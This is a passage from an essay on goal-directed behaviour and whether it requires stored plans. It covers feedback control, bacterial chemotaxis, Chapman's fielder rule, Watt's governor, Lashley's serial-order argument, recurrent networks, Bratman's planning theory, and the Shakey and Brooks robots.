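The two devices respond identically to every temperature, so no experiment on their behaviour could reveal which target each one has, but an engineer could quickly find out by opening them.

*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage in which Rosenblueth and Wiener also asked what difference it would make to the analysis if a car chasing a man along a road were steered by a mechanism instead of a driver. The philosopher Hans Jonas answered, in effect, that it matters whose purpose it is, since a torpedo serves someone else's purpose. Yet a weapon can home in on people its designer never meant to harm, so the designer's purpose does not settle what the weapon pursues. Jonas's distinction concerns who is responsible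 for the goal, and a device can tend towards a condition whether the purpose is its own or someone else's.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of goals that do not exist. A cat may crouch at a mousehole that has no mouse in it. If a goal is a relation to some other object, it is hard to say what the cat is related to. Ralph Barton Perry had described a similar case in 1918, in which someone hunts for a pin that is not there.

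It is not enough to reply that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, as *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains. She would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by this test she is hunting for cream too, which was Scheffler's point about multiple goals. The test also fails if her owner would always offer her salmon when a mouse came out, because she would then not chase the mouse, although she is waiting for one now. Adding "provided that nothing interferes" makes the statement true of everything if interference means anything that stops her from catching the mouse.

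A different reply places the goal inside the agent, as a representation of the condition it seeks. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally have representations. But a heater's dial, set to 20, physically fixes its target temperature even if the house is too cold ever to reach it. Turning the dial changes the heater's behaviour, whether or not the dial counts as a representation. A target of this kind can exist without the condition it specifies, and it requires no list of future actions.

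### Keeping perceptions at reference values

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the American engineer William Powers built a general theory of behaviour on such internal targets. He argued that organisms control what they perceive and make whatever movements this requires. Each control system compares a perceptual signal with a reference signal, which specifies how strong the perception should be, and turns the difference into action. In this theory, the waiting cat has a reference signal for a perception she does not yet have.

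One of his demonstrations uses two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds the free end of one band and tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table, while another person moves the free end of the other band. The first person need only watch the knot, but their hand moves in a mirror image of the second person's. An observer might mistake the second person's movements for stimuli and the first person's for responses. The close match between the hands reflects the properties of the rubber, just as z in the heater ends up equal to the heat loss.

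Powers turned this into a test of which variable a person is controlling. The experimenter guesses the variable, disturbs it, and checks whether it moves as far as it would if nobody were resisting. If it does, the guess is wrong. The two heaters above would still pass this test equally well.

Powers explained complicated behaviour by arranging the systems in levels. A driver's system for staying in lane sets a reference position for the steering wheel, and lower systems adjust the muscles until the wheel reaches it. No level issues a list of muscle commands. Yin takes the same view in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, arguing that organisms are collections of feedback systems and that psychology's usual input-to-output model does not apply to them.

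The theory removes plans for movements, but a person may still have a plan for a sequence of perceptions. Powers's higher levels control sequences and "programs", which set out perceptions to bring about in order, with branches that depend on what happens. He also described an imagination mode, in which a system receives its own reference signals back as though they were perceptions. A program is a plan if someone forms it from a goal and the present situation and then acts on it.

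Another common objection is that feedback is too slow for skilled movement. IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered* replies that negative feedback nearly always makes a system respond faster, as the engineer H. S. Black found with vacuum-tube amplifiers. This is correct for components that are slow to respond. With a gain of 0.9, the heater removes nine tenths of a deviation in a single step. But feedback does not help when the information itself arrives late, as it does for the striking snake, because a delay lowers the gain the loop can use without oscillating.

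### How a bacterium resets itself

*E. coli*, a gut bacterium, finds food without steering towards it. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then swims off again in a largely random direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards food last longer. Experiments by Segall, Block and Berg in 1986 showed that it detects the rise by comparing the concentration over roughly the last second with that over the three seconds before.

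To keep responding to changes, the cell must get used to any steady concentration. After a sudden rise in aspartate, its tumbling drops and then returns almost exactly to the earlier rate, even though the aspartate is still there. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that does not depend on finely tuned quantities. Let A be the activity of the receptors, which makes the cell tumble, and let m be the number of methyl groups (small chemical tags) on them. More tags mean more activity. One enzyme adds tags at a constant rate r, and another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate proportional to A:

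dm/dt = r − bA

The number of tags stops changing only when the activity A equals r/b, which does not depend on the concentration of aspartate. When aspartate lowers A, the cell adds tags faster than it removes them until A returns to r/b. In simulations, Barkai and Leibler varied the model's rate constants widely, and in most cases the model still adapted almost exactly.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this prediction in living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*. They varied the amount of the tag-adding enzyme from about half to about fifty times the normal level. The steady rate of tumbling changed a great deal, as the equation predicts, because more of the enzyme raises r and with it the resting activity. The time the cells took to adapt also changed a great deal, but they still returned to their own earlier rate of tumbling, within measurement error.

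Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) identified the mechanism as integral feedback in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. If A* is the resting activity r/b, the equation becomes dm/dt = −b(A − A*), so the tags accumulate past errors exactly as z does in the heater. Yi and colleagues also argued that any system that adapts this exactly, whatever its parameters, must contain integral feedback. This is a case of what engineers call the internal model principle.

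The loop holds receptor activity at a fixed level, and brief departures from that level have the further effect of bringing the cell to food. The tags record recent concentrations and hold no information about where the cell will swim next. The bacterium swims towards food from many starting points and in many surroundings, so it has a goal in the sense used here, but no part of this mechanism is a plan.

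### Running to a place without knowing where it is

A fielder who runs to catch a high ball seems to need a prediction, since the ball will come down somewhere that she has not yet reached. The physicist Seville Chapman showed in *Catching a Baseball* (1968) that she could do without one. Ignore air resistance and the fielder's own height, and suppose that the ball travels 20 metres per second horizontally and stays up for 4 seconds, so that it lands 80 metres away. Let α be the angle at which she looks up to see it. If she stands where it will land, then after t seconds

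tan α = gt / 2v = 0.245t

where g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent rises at a steady rate. From anywhere else it does not:

| Fielder's distance from the batter | tan α after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (ball will pass overhead) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 80 m (ball will arrive) | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
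| 90 m (ball will fall short) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The rule is to run backwards if the tangent of the ball's elevation angle is rising at an increasing rate, and forwards if the rate is decreasing. A fielder who keeps the rate constant reaches the landing place at the same time as the ball. This is feedback control with a target acceleration of zero, and it gives no prediction of where the ball will land.

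For *Do fielders know where to go to catch the ball or only how to get there?*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) filmed skilled fielders running to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent of their gaze's elevation angle close to zero. They did not hurry to a spot and wait there, as would have been natural if they had known where the ball would land.

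Ordinary catches are poor tests of Chapman's rule, because a fielder who predicts the landing point may run along much the same path as one who follows the rule. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) therefore had experienced players wear headsets and chase simulated balls whose vertical motion changed in mid-flight. The players adjusted their running as Chapman's rule predicts. The results conflicted with the theory that fielders predict the landing point from a mental model of the ball's flight, and with the theory that they keep the ball's image moving along a straight line.

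That is good evidence that fielders don't predict the landing spot once and then run to it, but it is harder to rule out that they plan continuously. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, modelled a catcher who chooses the best movements given noisy vision and a delay in reacting. They did not build Chapman's rule or its rivals into the model, but the optimal solutions reproduced four such rules whenever the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball. The optimal catcher relied more on prediction when reaction time was long compared with the flight, or when vision was poor relative to the unpredictability of the motion. So a person whose running fits the rule may be following it directly, or may be calculating a plan that produces the same movements. The rule alone is enough to catch a ball that stays in view, but it can't guide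 a fielder who turns her back on the ball and sprints.

### Watt's governor and the question of representation

In the late 1780s James Watt fitted his steam engines with a governor to hold their speed steady. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Like the heater without its integral term, the governor leaves a shortfall, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load.

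The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor the centre of an argument about minds in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). One can reconstruct it in five steps:

1. A computer could do the governor's job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a change to the valve, making the change and starting again.
2. Such a device works by computing with representations, in a sequence of separate steps.
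3. Watt's governor does the same job without representations, computation or separate steps.
4. So a task that seems to call for computation may not need it.
5. Cognition may resemble the governor more than the computer, and in that case thinking need not be computation.

Van Gelder concluded only that cognition might work this way, and cited mathematical models of decision-making as evidence that it could. The dispute has centred on step 3. The arms' angle clearly rises and falls with the engine's speed, so one might say that it represents the speed. Van Gelder answered that correlation alone is not representation, and that even the correlation holds only when the engine is running steadily, because at other times the angle lags behind. Angle and speed continuously influence each other, and he thought that the equations for this coupling describe their relationship better than saying that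 one represents the other.

William Bechtel disagreed in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He counts something as a representation if it carries information about a thing and another part of the system uses it to deal with that thing. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve uses it to regulate that speed. An engineer explaining why Watt added the arms would have to mention this. The lag is not a serious problem for Bechtel, since a representation can be out of date.

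Bechtel seems to have the stronger argument, at least if representation requires no more than his definition says. But his reply doesn't show that the governor has a plan. The angle represents the engine's current or very recent speed, and it doesn't list future valve settings or result from comparing them. A system can therefore represent its surroundings and pursue a goal without planning, so showing that an animal's brain represents something is not enough to show that the animal plans.

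### Stuck in the pocket

For the bacterium, the fielder and the steam engine, the right action reduces the error. But on the grid, the device that always reduces its distance to the goal gets stuck at (3,3) with an error of 2. A higher gain would only make it push harder against the wall. An integral term would add 2 to the stored sum at every step without limit, which engineers call "windup", and the device would still be stuck.

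Feedback can work on this grid if the device instead measures the number of moves to the goal through open cells. That number is 8 at (3,3), 7 at (2,3) and 6 at (2,2), so a device that always reduced it would back out of the pocket and go round. But someone has to know where the walls are to calculate it.

Sometimes the surroundings provide the right error without the device having to work it out. Suppose (5,3) gives off a scent that spreads through the open cells, fades at a steady rate and cannot pass through walls. Once the scent has settled, every open cell except the source has a neighbour with a stronger scent. A device that always moves to the neighbour with the strongest scent will reach the goal from anywhere on the grid, including the bottom of the pocket.

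## Arguments that behaviour needs stored plans

Several psychologists and philosophers have argued that an agent must hold the order of its actions internally before it carries them out. They argue from cases like piano playing, where nothing about one key indicates which key comes next. A device on the grid, by contrast, can find its way from any cell by following a scent that fades with distance.

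### Lashley and the problem of serial order

In the first half of the twentieth century, many American psychologists explained sequences of behaviour as chains of reflexes. The sensation of making one movement triggers the next, the sensation of that one triggers a third, and so on. Karl Lashley, an American neurophysiologist, attacked this theory in "The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior" (1951). His main argument runs like this:

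1. If the sensation from each movement triggers the next, the interval between movements cannot be shorter than the time a sensation takes to produce a movement.
2. In fast skilled sequences, the interval is shorter than that.
3. When people make mistakes in a sequence, they often produce a later item too early, so that item must already have been active.
4. Therefore something inside the person holds the order of the coming movements.

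Lashley supported the claim about speed with two figures. A musician's finger strokes can reach 16 per second, or one every 62.5 milliseconds, while the reaction time to a touch on the arm or a movement of it is about 125 milliseconds. Typists can also keep the interval between keystrokes below this reaction time for much longer periods. The fastest typists that Gentner had studied, in *Expertise in Typewriting*, averaged more than nine keystrokes per second for an hour, or less than 111 milliseconds for each. *The neuro-pianist* repeats a figure from Rumelhart and Norman of 30 notes per second for piano playing, which would reduce the interval to 33 milliseconds.

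Premise 1 has a gap. At 16 strokes per second, a sensation that takes 125 milliseconds to have an effect comes too late for the next stroke but just in time for the one after that. Speed therefore rules out a chain in which each movement triggers the next, but not one in which it triggers the movement after next. Lashley had separate evidence against any chain that depends on sensation. He had examined a man who could not feel his knee move after a gunshot wound but could still move it a set distance accurately.

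The chain might also run entirely inside the brain, with the command for one movement triggering the next. Speed is not evidence against this version. Lashley replied that the same movements occur in different orders. For example, "tire" has the same three sounds as "right", in reverse. A fixed link from the vowel to "t" would produce "right" correctly but would give the wrong sound in "tire". To choose the next sound, the speaker needs some trace of which word they are saying.

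The evidence from errors (premise 3) includes spoonerisms, such as "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen". According to *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning*, Lashley thought that a central mechanism excites the units of a sequence before their turn, and that the pattern of excitation controls their order. Later "competitive queuing" models make this precise. Suppose the opening sounds of "dear" and "queen" have strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. The system produces the stronger sound first and then suppresses it, leaving the other for the later position. If random variation makes the second sound stronger than the first, the two change places.

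*Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* adds that an item produced too early nearly always belongs to the same category as the one it displaces, as when a noun replaces a noun. Direct links between words would not produce this pattern, because a noun would be linked most strongly to whatever usually follows it, which is often a verb.

*The neuro-pianist* takes Lashley to have shown that a single motor plan covers the whole sequence, but errors in music suggest that preparation reaches less far ahead. *Context and meter enhance long-range planning in music performance* reports that wrongly placed notes come from an average of three or four positions away. Late repetitions of earlier notes are about as common as notes played too early, and a fading trace of the notes already played could explain the repetitions without any preparation of later ones.

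Researchers have since found other signs of preparation, which Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) collect in *The problem of serial order in behavior*. People take longer to begin a longer sequence, even when they know it in advance and are only waiting for a signal to start. In Saul Sternberg's model of this delay, which *C-SMB 2.0* describes, the person first loads a short program for each movement into a temporary store. When the signal comes, they search the store for the first program, which takes longer when the store holds more programs.

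This is strong evidence that skilled people hold several upcoming movements in memory at once. But a stored order, like the one on the wind-up toy's cam, is not always a plan. A pianist who has practised a passage for years may have formed its order long before the performance. Speech is a better example of planning, because a speaker often composes a new sentence to suit the moment and still makes errors that anticipate its later words.

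Rosenbaum and colleagues describe an experiment by Jax and Rosenbaum that suggests how people form such orders for new movements. Participants slid an upright rod across a table to move an image of their arm on a screen from a central circle to a target. Sometimes an obstacle blocked the way and they had to go round it. On the next trial, with no obstacle, they often still took a curved path, even though the target was now in a different direction. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that people make each plan by altering the last one where the new movement differs, rather than computing it from scratch. Zhi-Xuan's formula for an agent that replans likewise includes the previous plan.

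### A network that makes coffee

Lashley also believed that plans are hierarchical, with larger units containing smaller ones. Making coffee, for example, can include adding sugar, which includes opening the packet and pouring. A natural assumption is that the brain has a unit for each level, and that the unit for making coffee activates the unit for adding sugar. Psychologists call such units schemas.

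Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained an artificial neural network to make coffee without them. The network is recurrent, which means that its internal activity at one step feeds into the next step. In simplified form:

h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1))

a(t) = q(h(t))

Here x(t) is the network's input, which describes the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, h(t) is its internal activity, and a(t) is its action. The action changes the simulated kitchen, which supplies the next input. During training, a program compared the network's action at each step with the correct one and adjusted the network's connection strengths. After enough examples, the network could make tea, or add coffee grounds, sugar and cream and then drink the coffee, even though none of its units stood for "add sugar".

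Adding sugar is the difficult part because the steps are the same for both drinks, but afterwards the coffee may still need cream, whereas the tea is ready to drink. The network must therefore carry information about which drink it is making through a series of identical steps. Botvinick and Plaut found that its internal activity was very similar while sugaring coffee and while sugaring tea, but the small difference was enough to lead to the right action afterwards. When they added random noise to the activity, the network made slips like those of distracted people, such as putting cream in the tea.

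Botvinick and Bylsma tested a surprising prediction of this model: interruptions should cause more mistakes in the middle of a subtask than at its end, when a person has to choose the next one. In the network, the activity patterns for the two drinks are most similar in the middle of a shared subtask, so a disturbance there is more likely to turn one into the other. The mistake appears only later, when the subtask ends. They had people make coffee repeatedly while interrupting them often, and the results matched the prediction. A hierarchy of schemas could perhaps produce the same effect, but it does not obviously predict it.

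Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had built a rival model, in which schemas and goals are separate units that excite and inhibit one another. A goal such as "sugar in the coffee" can activate either of two schemas, one for adding it from a bowl and one for adding it from a packet. In their reply, *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, they compared the two models in further simulations and argued that Botvinick and Plaut's network could not explain how flexible people are. They held that schemas and goals affect behaviour, whereas Botvinick and Plaut had treated them, at least in routine tasks, as descriptions with no causal role.

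If the sugar bowl is empty, someone who represents the goal of sweet coffee can look for honey, even if they have never used it before. A network that has learned only which action follows which has no basis for choosing honey over salt. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments that support Cooper and Shallice on this point. People readily adapted a routine when circumstances changed, and what they did depended on more than how often one step had followed another.

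These objections concern flexibility, which does not necessarily require abandoning recurrent networks. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also argues that the coffee network cannot account for goal-directedness and that its training is implausible, since few people learn to make coffee by having every action corrected. It instead proposes two networks that learn from rewards. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, kept a recurrent network but connected it to a system for deliberate control.

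*Self-organization of action hierarchy and compositionality by reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a simulated two-wheeled robot that learned to reach a red, a green and a blue target in that order, with no signal showing which was next. Its network had a fast lower level of 100 units and a slower upper level of 50. After training, the lower level handled movement towards a target and the upper level handled the order of the targets. The experimenters did not assign these roles, but they made the division more likely by building in two levels that ran at different speeds.

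So a controller can carry out a nested routine without a nested set of units, and an observer cannot infer such units from the routine. This weakens Lashley's claim about hierarchy much more than his claim about order, because the coffee network holds the order internally, partly in its connections and partly in h(t). But h(t) is not a plan as defined here. Like the stored number z in the heater, it influences every later action, but it results from training and recent input rather than from working out a course of action to reach a goal.

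An older network, described in Jordan's *Serial Order* (1986), comes closer. It had a set of "plan units" whose activity stayed constant throughout a sequence, while other units fed back the network's latest output. A different pattern on the plan units produced a different sequence. If an agent chose a pattern because of its goal and present situation, the pattern would arguably be a plan, even though it only labels the sequence and the connections supply the individual steps.

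### Hammering a nail

In 1960, psychologists who wanted to put plans at the centre of their subject had to answer a complaint from Edwin Guthrie. Edward Tolman had proposed that rats in mazes use internal maps, and Guthrie objected that Tolman's theory left the rat at the choice point buried in thought, since a map does not move anyone's legs. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) set out to fill this gap in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. Their case can be put in four steps:

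1. What an organism knows does not by itself determine what it does.
2. So some process has to turn its knowledge into an ordered series of actions.
3. Behaviour has parts within parts, which a simple chain of reflexes cannot organise.
4. The process must therefore be hierarchical, and such a process is a Plan.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram defined a "Plan", which they capitalised, as any hierarchical process in the organism that can control the order in which it performs a sequence of operations. They compared it to a computer program. The basic unit of a Plan is the TOTE, which stands for "test, operate, test, exit". The organism tests whether some condition holds. If it does not, the organism acts to bring it about and tests again, repeating this until the condition holds.

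Their main example was hammering a nail until its head is flush with the wood. Suppose the head sticks up by 20 millimetres and each blow drives it in by 8. The carpenter tests the nail and finds it is not flush, so she begins the operation, which contains two smaller TOTEs. In the first, she tests whether the hammer is up and raises it until it is. In the second, she tests whether the hammer has come down on the nail and swings it until it has. She then tests the nail again. It sticks up by 12 millimetres, so she repeats the operation. The nail sticks up by 4 millimetres after the second blow and is flush after the third, so she stops.

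This Plan does not specify three blows. In harder wood, where each blow drives the nail in by 4 millimetres, the same Plan produces five. Every TOTE is a feedback loop, so the theory fits both sides of the dispute about plans and feedback. Miller and colleagues agreed with the cyberneticists that feedback controls action, and with Lashley that an internal hierarchy controls its order. William Powers later also arranged feedback loops in levels, but in his theory all the levels run at once, while a TOTE passes control from one test or operation to the next.

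The second step of their argument applies only to some kinds of knowledge. A map of a maze doesn't specify actions, so something has to work out a route from it. But the device that follows a scent on the grid has a rule that links what it registers directly to what it does. The coffee network also casts doubt on the third step, because it organises behaviour into parts within parts without having units for those parts.

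Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about Plans with a capital letter, a much broader category than plans as defined here. Miller and colleagues counted instincts as inherited, inflexible Plans, so the goose that rolls her egg has one. The carpenter has a plan in the narrower sense if she worked out that morning how to put up a shelf with the nails she had, and kept the result in mind as a set of subgoals. If she only carries out a well-practised routine whenever she sees a nail sticking up, the TOTE describes what she does just as well, but she may have no plan in that sense. Miller and colleagues also suggest that most new Plans are old ones with small changes, which fits the curved paths that people take after an obstacle has gone.

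### Bratman's argument from limited time

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different reason for plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He was concerned with how people manage their lives over days or years when they have little time to think:

1. Deliberation takes time, so an agent with limited time cannot deliberate afresh before every action.
2. Such an agent often has goals that it can reach only if its present actions fit with its own later actions and with what other people do.
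3. To make them fit, it must settle some matters in advance and rely on their staying settled.
4. Intentions that settle matters in this way make up partial plans, so such an agent needs partial plans.

Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to visit her brother on Thursday. Her plan is partial, since she has not chosen a train. But she already has to work out how to get there, and the decision rules out some options, such as a dentist's appointment on Thursday afternoon. Her brother can buy food for two because he expects her. A mere desire to see him would do none of this, because she could also have many desires that conflict with it. On Bratman's account, she also does not keep reconsidering the decision, though she does reconsider if something important changes, such as the trains going on strike.

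Settling some choices in advance can save a lot of thinking. If a person faces ten choices with three options each, she has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible combinations, and comparing them all at one second each would take more than 16 hours. If she settles five of the choices on Monday and the other five later, she compares 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, combinations each time, which takes about eight minutes in all. She may miss the best combination, because her first five choices may rule it out.

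An agent that cannot deliberate before every action can also save time by using habits, simple rules or a table of responses instead of stored plans. Even when time is limited, committing to a plan can help or hurt, depending on how fast the agent's surroundings change. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with simulated agents on a grid, where holes worth points appeared and disappeared. "Bold" agents finished each plan before they thought again, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the holes changed slowly, because they wasted less time on planning, but the cautious agents did better when the holes changed fast.

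Premise 3 assumes that the agent itself has to keep matters settled, but sometimes the state of the world is enough to keep them settled. At (2,3) on the grid, the routes along the top and the bottom are equally short. An agent with no memory might choose the top by tossing a coin and move up to (2,2). From there the top route takes six more moves and the bottom route eight, so the agent's position records the choice, and the agent will keep to the top without having to remember it.

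But suppose the agent has agreed to meet another agent on the way, at (3,1) on the top edge and not at (3,5) on the bottom one. Nothing on the grid records the agreement, so the agent can keep it only by storing the subgoal of reaching (3,1) before it goes on to (5,3). Bratman's argument is most convincing here, because a one-off arrangement cannot be a habit and no error signal leads the agent to the meeting point. Even here, the agents could put up a sign at the fork. People often do the equivalent with diaries and calendars, and then need to remember little more than to look at them.

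The argument therefore shows that partial plans are very useful to agents with little time and many arrangements to keep, and that such agents need some lasting record of what they have decided. It does not show that goal-directed behaviour in general requires plans, and Bratman did not claim that it does. He thought of people as planning agents but accepted that other creatures, including many animals, could act for purposes without being planners.

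### Ryle's regress and Fodor's reply

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had argued much earlier that plans could not be what makes behaviour intelligent. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, according to which a person who acts intelligently does two things, first thinking out what to do and then doing it. His argument takes that view as its starting point and tries to show that it defeats itself:

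1. An action is intelligent only if an intelligent act of planning comes before it and guides it.
2. Planning is itself an action that a person can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So an earlier act of planning must guide the planning, a still earlier one must guide that, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts before doing anything.
5. Since people do act intelligently, the first statement is false.

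A defender of plans can respond by weakening the first statement. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person who opens a door uses their knowledge that turning the knob will open it, without first considering that fact. Similarly, a stored plan might guide an action without a separate act of consulting it. This reply covers only the use of a plan, which someone or something must still have formed.

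Jerry Fodor answered the regress more directly in "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968). He imagined a little man in the head who, when a person wants to tie their shoes, takes down a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and follows its instructions. Critics thought such explanations were empty, since the little man would need another little man inside his own head. Fodor replied that the instructions can break a task into simpler ones, and those into simpler ones still, until only elementary operations remain. The nervous system can do these without further instructions because of how it is built. The regress stops because the simplest steps in planning are not intelligent acts.

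A computer can plan a route across the grid without having a plan for every operation it uses. Its program compares routes by adding up distances, and the chip adds them because of how it is wired. Deciding how long to think could start another regress, since one can think about that decision too. The agent described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoids this by setting the limit on its search at random.

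Rosenbaum and colleagues give a shorter answer to the objection that a plan needs a little person in the head to write it. They regard a plan as a memory of what is to come, which should be no more mysterious than a memory of what has happened. This seems right about how a brain might store a plan, but it does not explain how the brain forms one. Future events cannot act on the brain and leave a trace, as past events can, so something has to work out what to do, and that still requires Fodor's elementary operations.

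Fodor's reply defends the claim that some behaviour depends on stored plans, but not the claim that all goal-directed behaviour does, at least if some elementary operations themselves have goals in the broad sense used here. A reflex loop that keeps a muscle at a set length against changing loads is a plausible example. The reply also leaves open how large an elementary operation can be. A child may need instructions for every loop of a shoelace, while a practised adult may tie the whole knot as a single step. Critics who built robots or watched people at work later argued that such steps could make up far more of intelligent behaviour than defenders of plans had supposed.

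## Robots and people that act without following a plan

Many of these critics were reacting to Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes it as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It could roll between rooms and push large boxes. A program called STRIPS worked out its plans, which made Shakey one of the first machines to put the stored-plan model into practice.

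### How Shakey planned

Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, gives the details. Shakey's computer kept a model of the world as a list of logical sentences, such as INROOM(BOX1, R2), which means that box 1 is in room 2. STRIPS also had a description, called an operator, of each thing the robot could do. An operator has a precondition, which must be true before the robot can act, a delete list of sentences that the action makes false, and an add list of sentences that it makes true. This is the operator for pushing an object through a door:

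```
PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2)
    Push object b through door d from room r1 into room r2.

Precondition:  INROOM(b, r1) and INROOM(ROBOT, r1)
               and CONNECTS(d, r1, r2)
Delete list:   INROOM(ROBOT, any room), INROOM(b, any room)
Add list:      INROOM(ROBOT, r2), INROOM(b, r2)
```

The lowercase letters are placeholders that STRIPS fills in for each case. STRIPS assumes that anything not on the two lists stays the same.

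Suppose the robot is in room R1, the box is in R2, door D1 joins the rooms, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS works backwards. It tries to prove that the goal is already true, fails, and looks for an operator whose add list would supply the missing sentence. PUSHTHRU would, if the box ended up in R1, so its precondition becomes the next subgoal. The box and the door are in the right places, but the robot is not in R2. Another operator, GOTHRU, would put it there, and the precondition for GOTHRU is already true. STRIPS then applies the two operators in order to its model and checks that the goal holds at the end. The result is a plan with two steps:

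GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), then PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)

In harder problems, several operators may look useful at each step, so STRIPS has to search through combinations of them. With ten candidates for each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences.

A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) considered making a new plan after every step, which would have avoided many execution problems, but they thought it would take too much computing. PLANEX instead used a list of the conditions that had to hold at each point for the rest of the plan to work. After each action, it checked these conditions from the end backwards, first whether the goal was already true, then whether the robot could go straight to the last step, and so on. It then performed the latest step that was possible. If Shakey had failed to get through the door, it would have tried again.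 If someone had carried the box into R1 and the model recorded the change, Shakey would have stopped. STRIPS had to make a new plan only if none of the steps was possible.

In one test, Shakey had to go into the next room and block a door there with a box. While it was on its way, the experimenters put another box in front of the doorway it was heading for. The camera was meant to detect the obstruction, and PLANEX could then send the robot through a different room. PLANEX did not need a new plan, because STRIPS had stored the old one with blanks for the rooms and doors. So Shakey had a plan in the full sense of the definition, but did not carry it out open loop.

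The robot worked only in very simple surroundings. The team painted the boxes plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and arranged the lighting to remove most shadows. At steep angles the camera still picked up the texture of the tiles, and the program detected obstacles that were not there. Describing seven rooms and three boxes took 170 sentences. Fikes and Nilsson later called STRIPS "extremely limited" because it assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed unless the robot changed it, none of which is true in an office full of people.

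Shakey planned only part of what it did, however. STRIPS arranged actions such as "go to" and "push", but each action was a ready-made routine that corrected its own errors. The team compared these routines to an animal's instincts. Brooks thought one could build a whole robot from such routines.

### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to how Shakey's designers had divided up the work. In Shakey, information passed from the camera to the model, then to the planner and then to the wheels, so a fault at any stage could stop the robot. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed dividing a robot into "activity producers" that run side by side, each connected to the world through its own sensing and acting. His paper *Intelligence without reason*, also from 1991, adds an argument from evolution that human intelligence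 developed gradually and much of what it grew out of is still present in other animals, so studying these precursors may show how higher thought could be organised.

His first robot of this kind, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers of control. The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object, stronger for nearer objects, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen stood in the middle of a room until someone came near, and then moved away.

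The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, this layer chose a random heading, added the pushes from the sonar to it, and sent the result to the motors in place of the lowest layer's command. The third layer looked for a distant open place and replaced the random heading with one that led there. Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a corridor and a person steps in its way. The sonar pushes turn the robot aside, although the third layer has no information about the person. The third layer then detects from how the wheels have actually turned that the robot is off course, and sends a new heading. If the third layer broke down, Allen would still wander without bumping into anything.

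Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because each new layer takes over, or subsumes, the work of the layers below it. The third layer stores a destination, which is not quite a plan because it is a single subgoal with no steps towards it. Allen would therefore get stuck in the pocket on the grid unless something switched the random wandering back on.

A later robot, Herbert, illustrates Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. Instead of relying on a model in memory, which can be wrong or out of date, a robot can look again at the world, which is always current and complete. Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, went round offices collecting empty drink cans. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something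 broke a beam of light between them, and then the arm drew back, so a person could put a can between the fingers and Herbert would take it away. Herbert's next step depended on the state of its wheels and fingers rather than on a record of a plan, which Shakey's programs used to find the next step.

Critics thought Brooks rejected every kind of internal representation. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his reply that he rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional methods of representing knowledge, but allowed partial models of the world. The destination stored by his own robot, Allen, looks rather like an explicit goal, so the robot does not quite fit this position. Richens and colleagues later offered their theorem about world models partly as a reply to Brooks.

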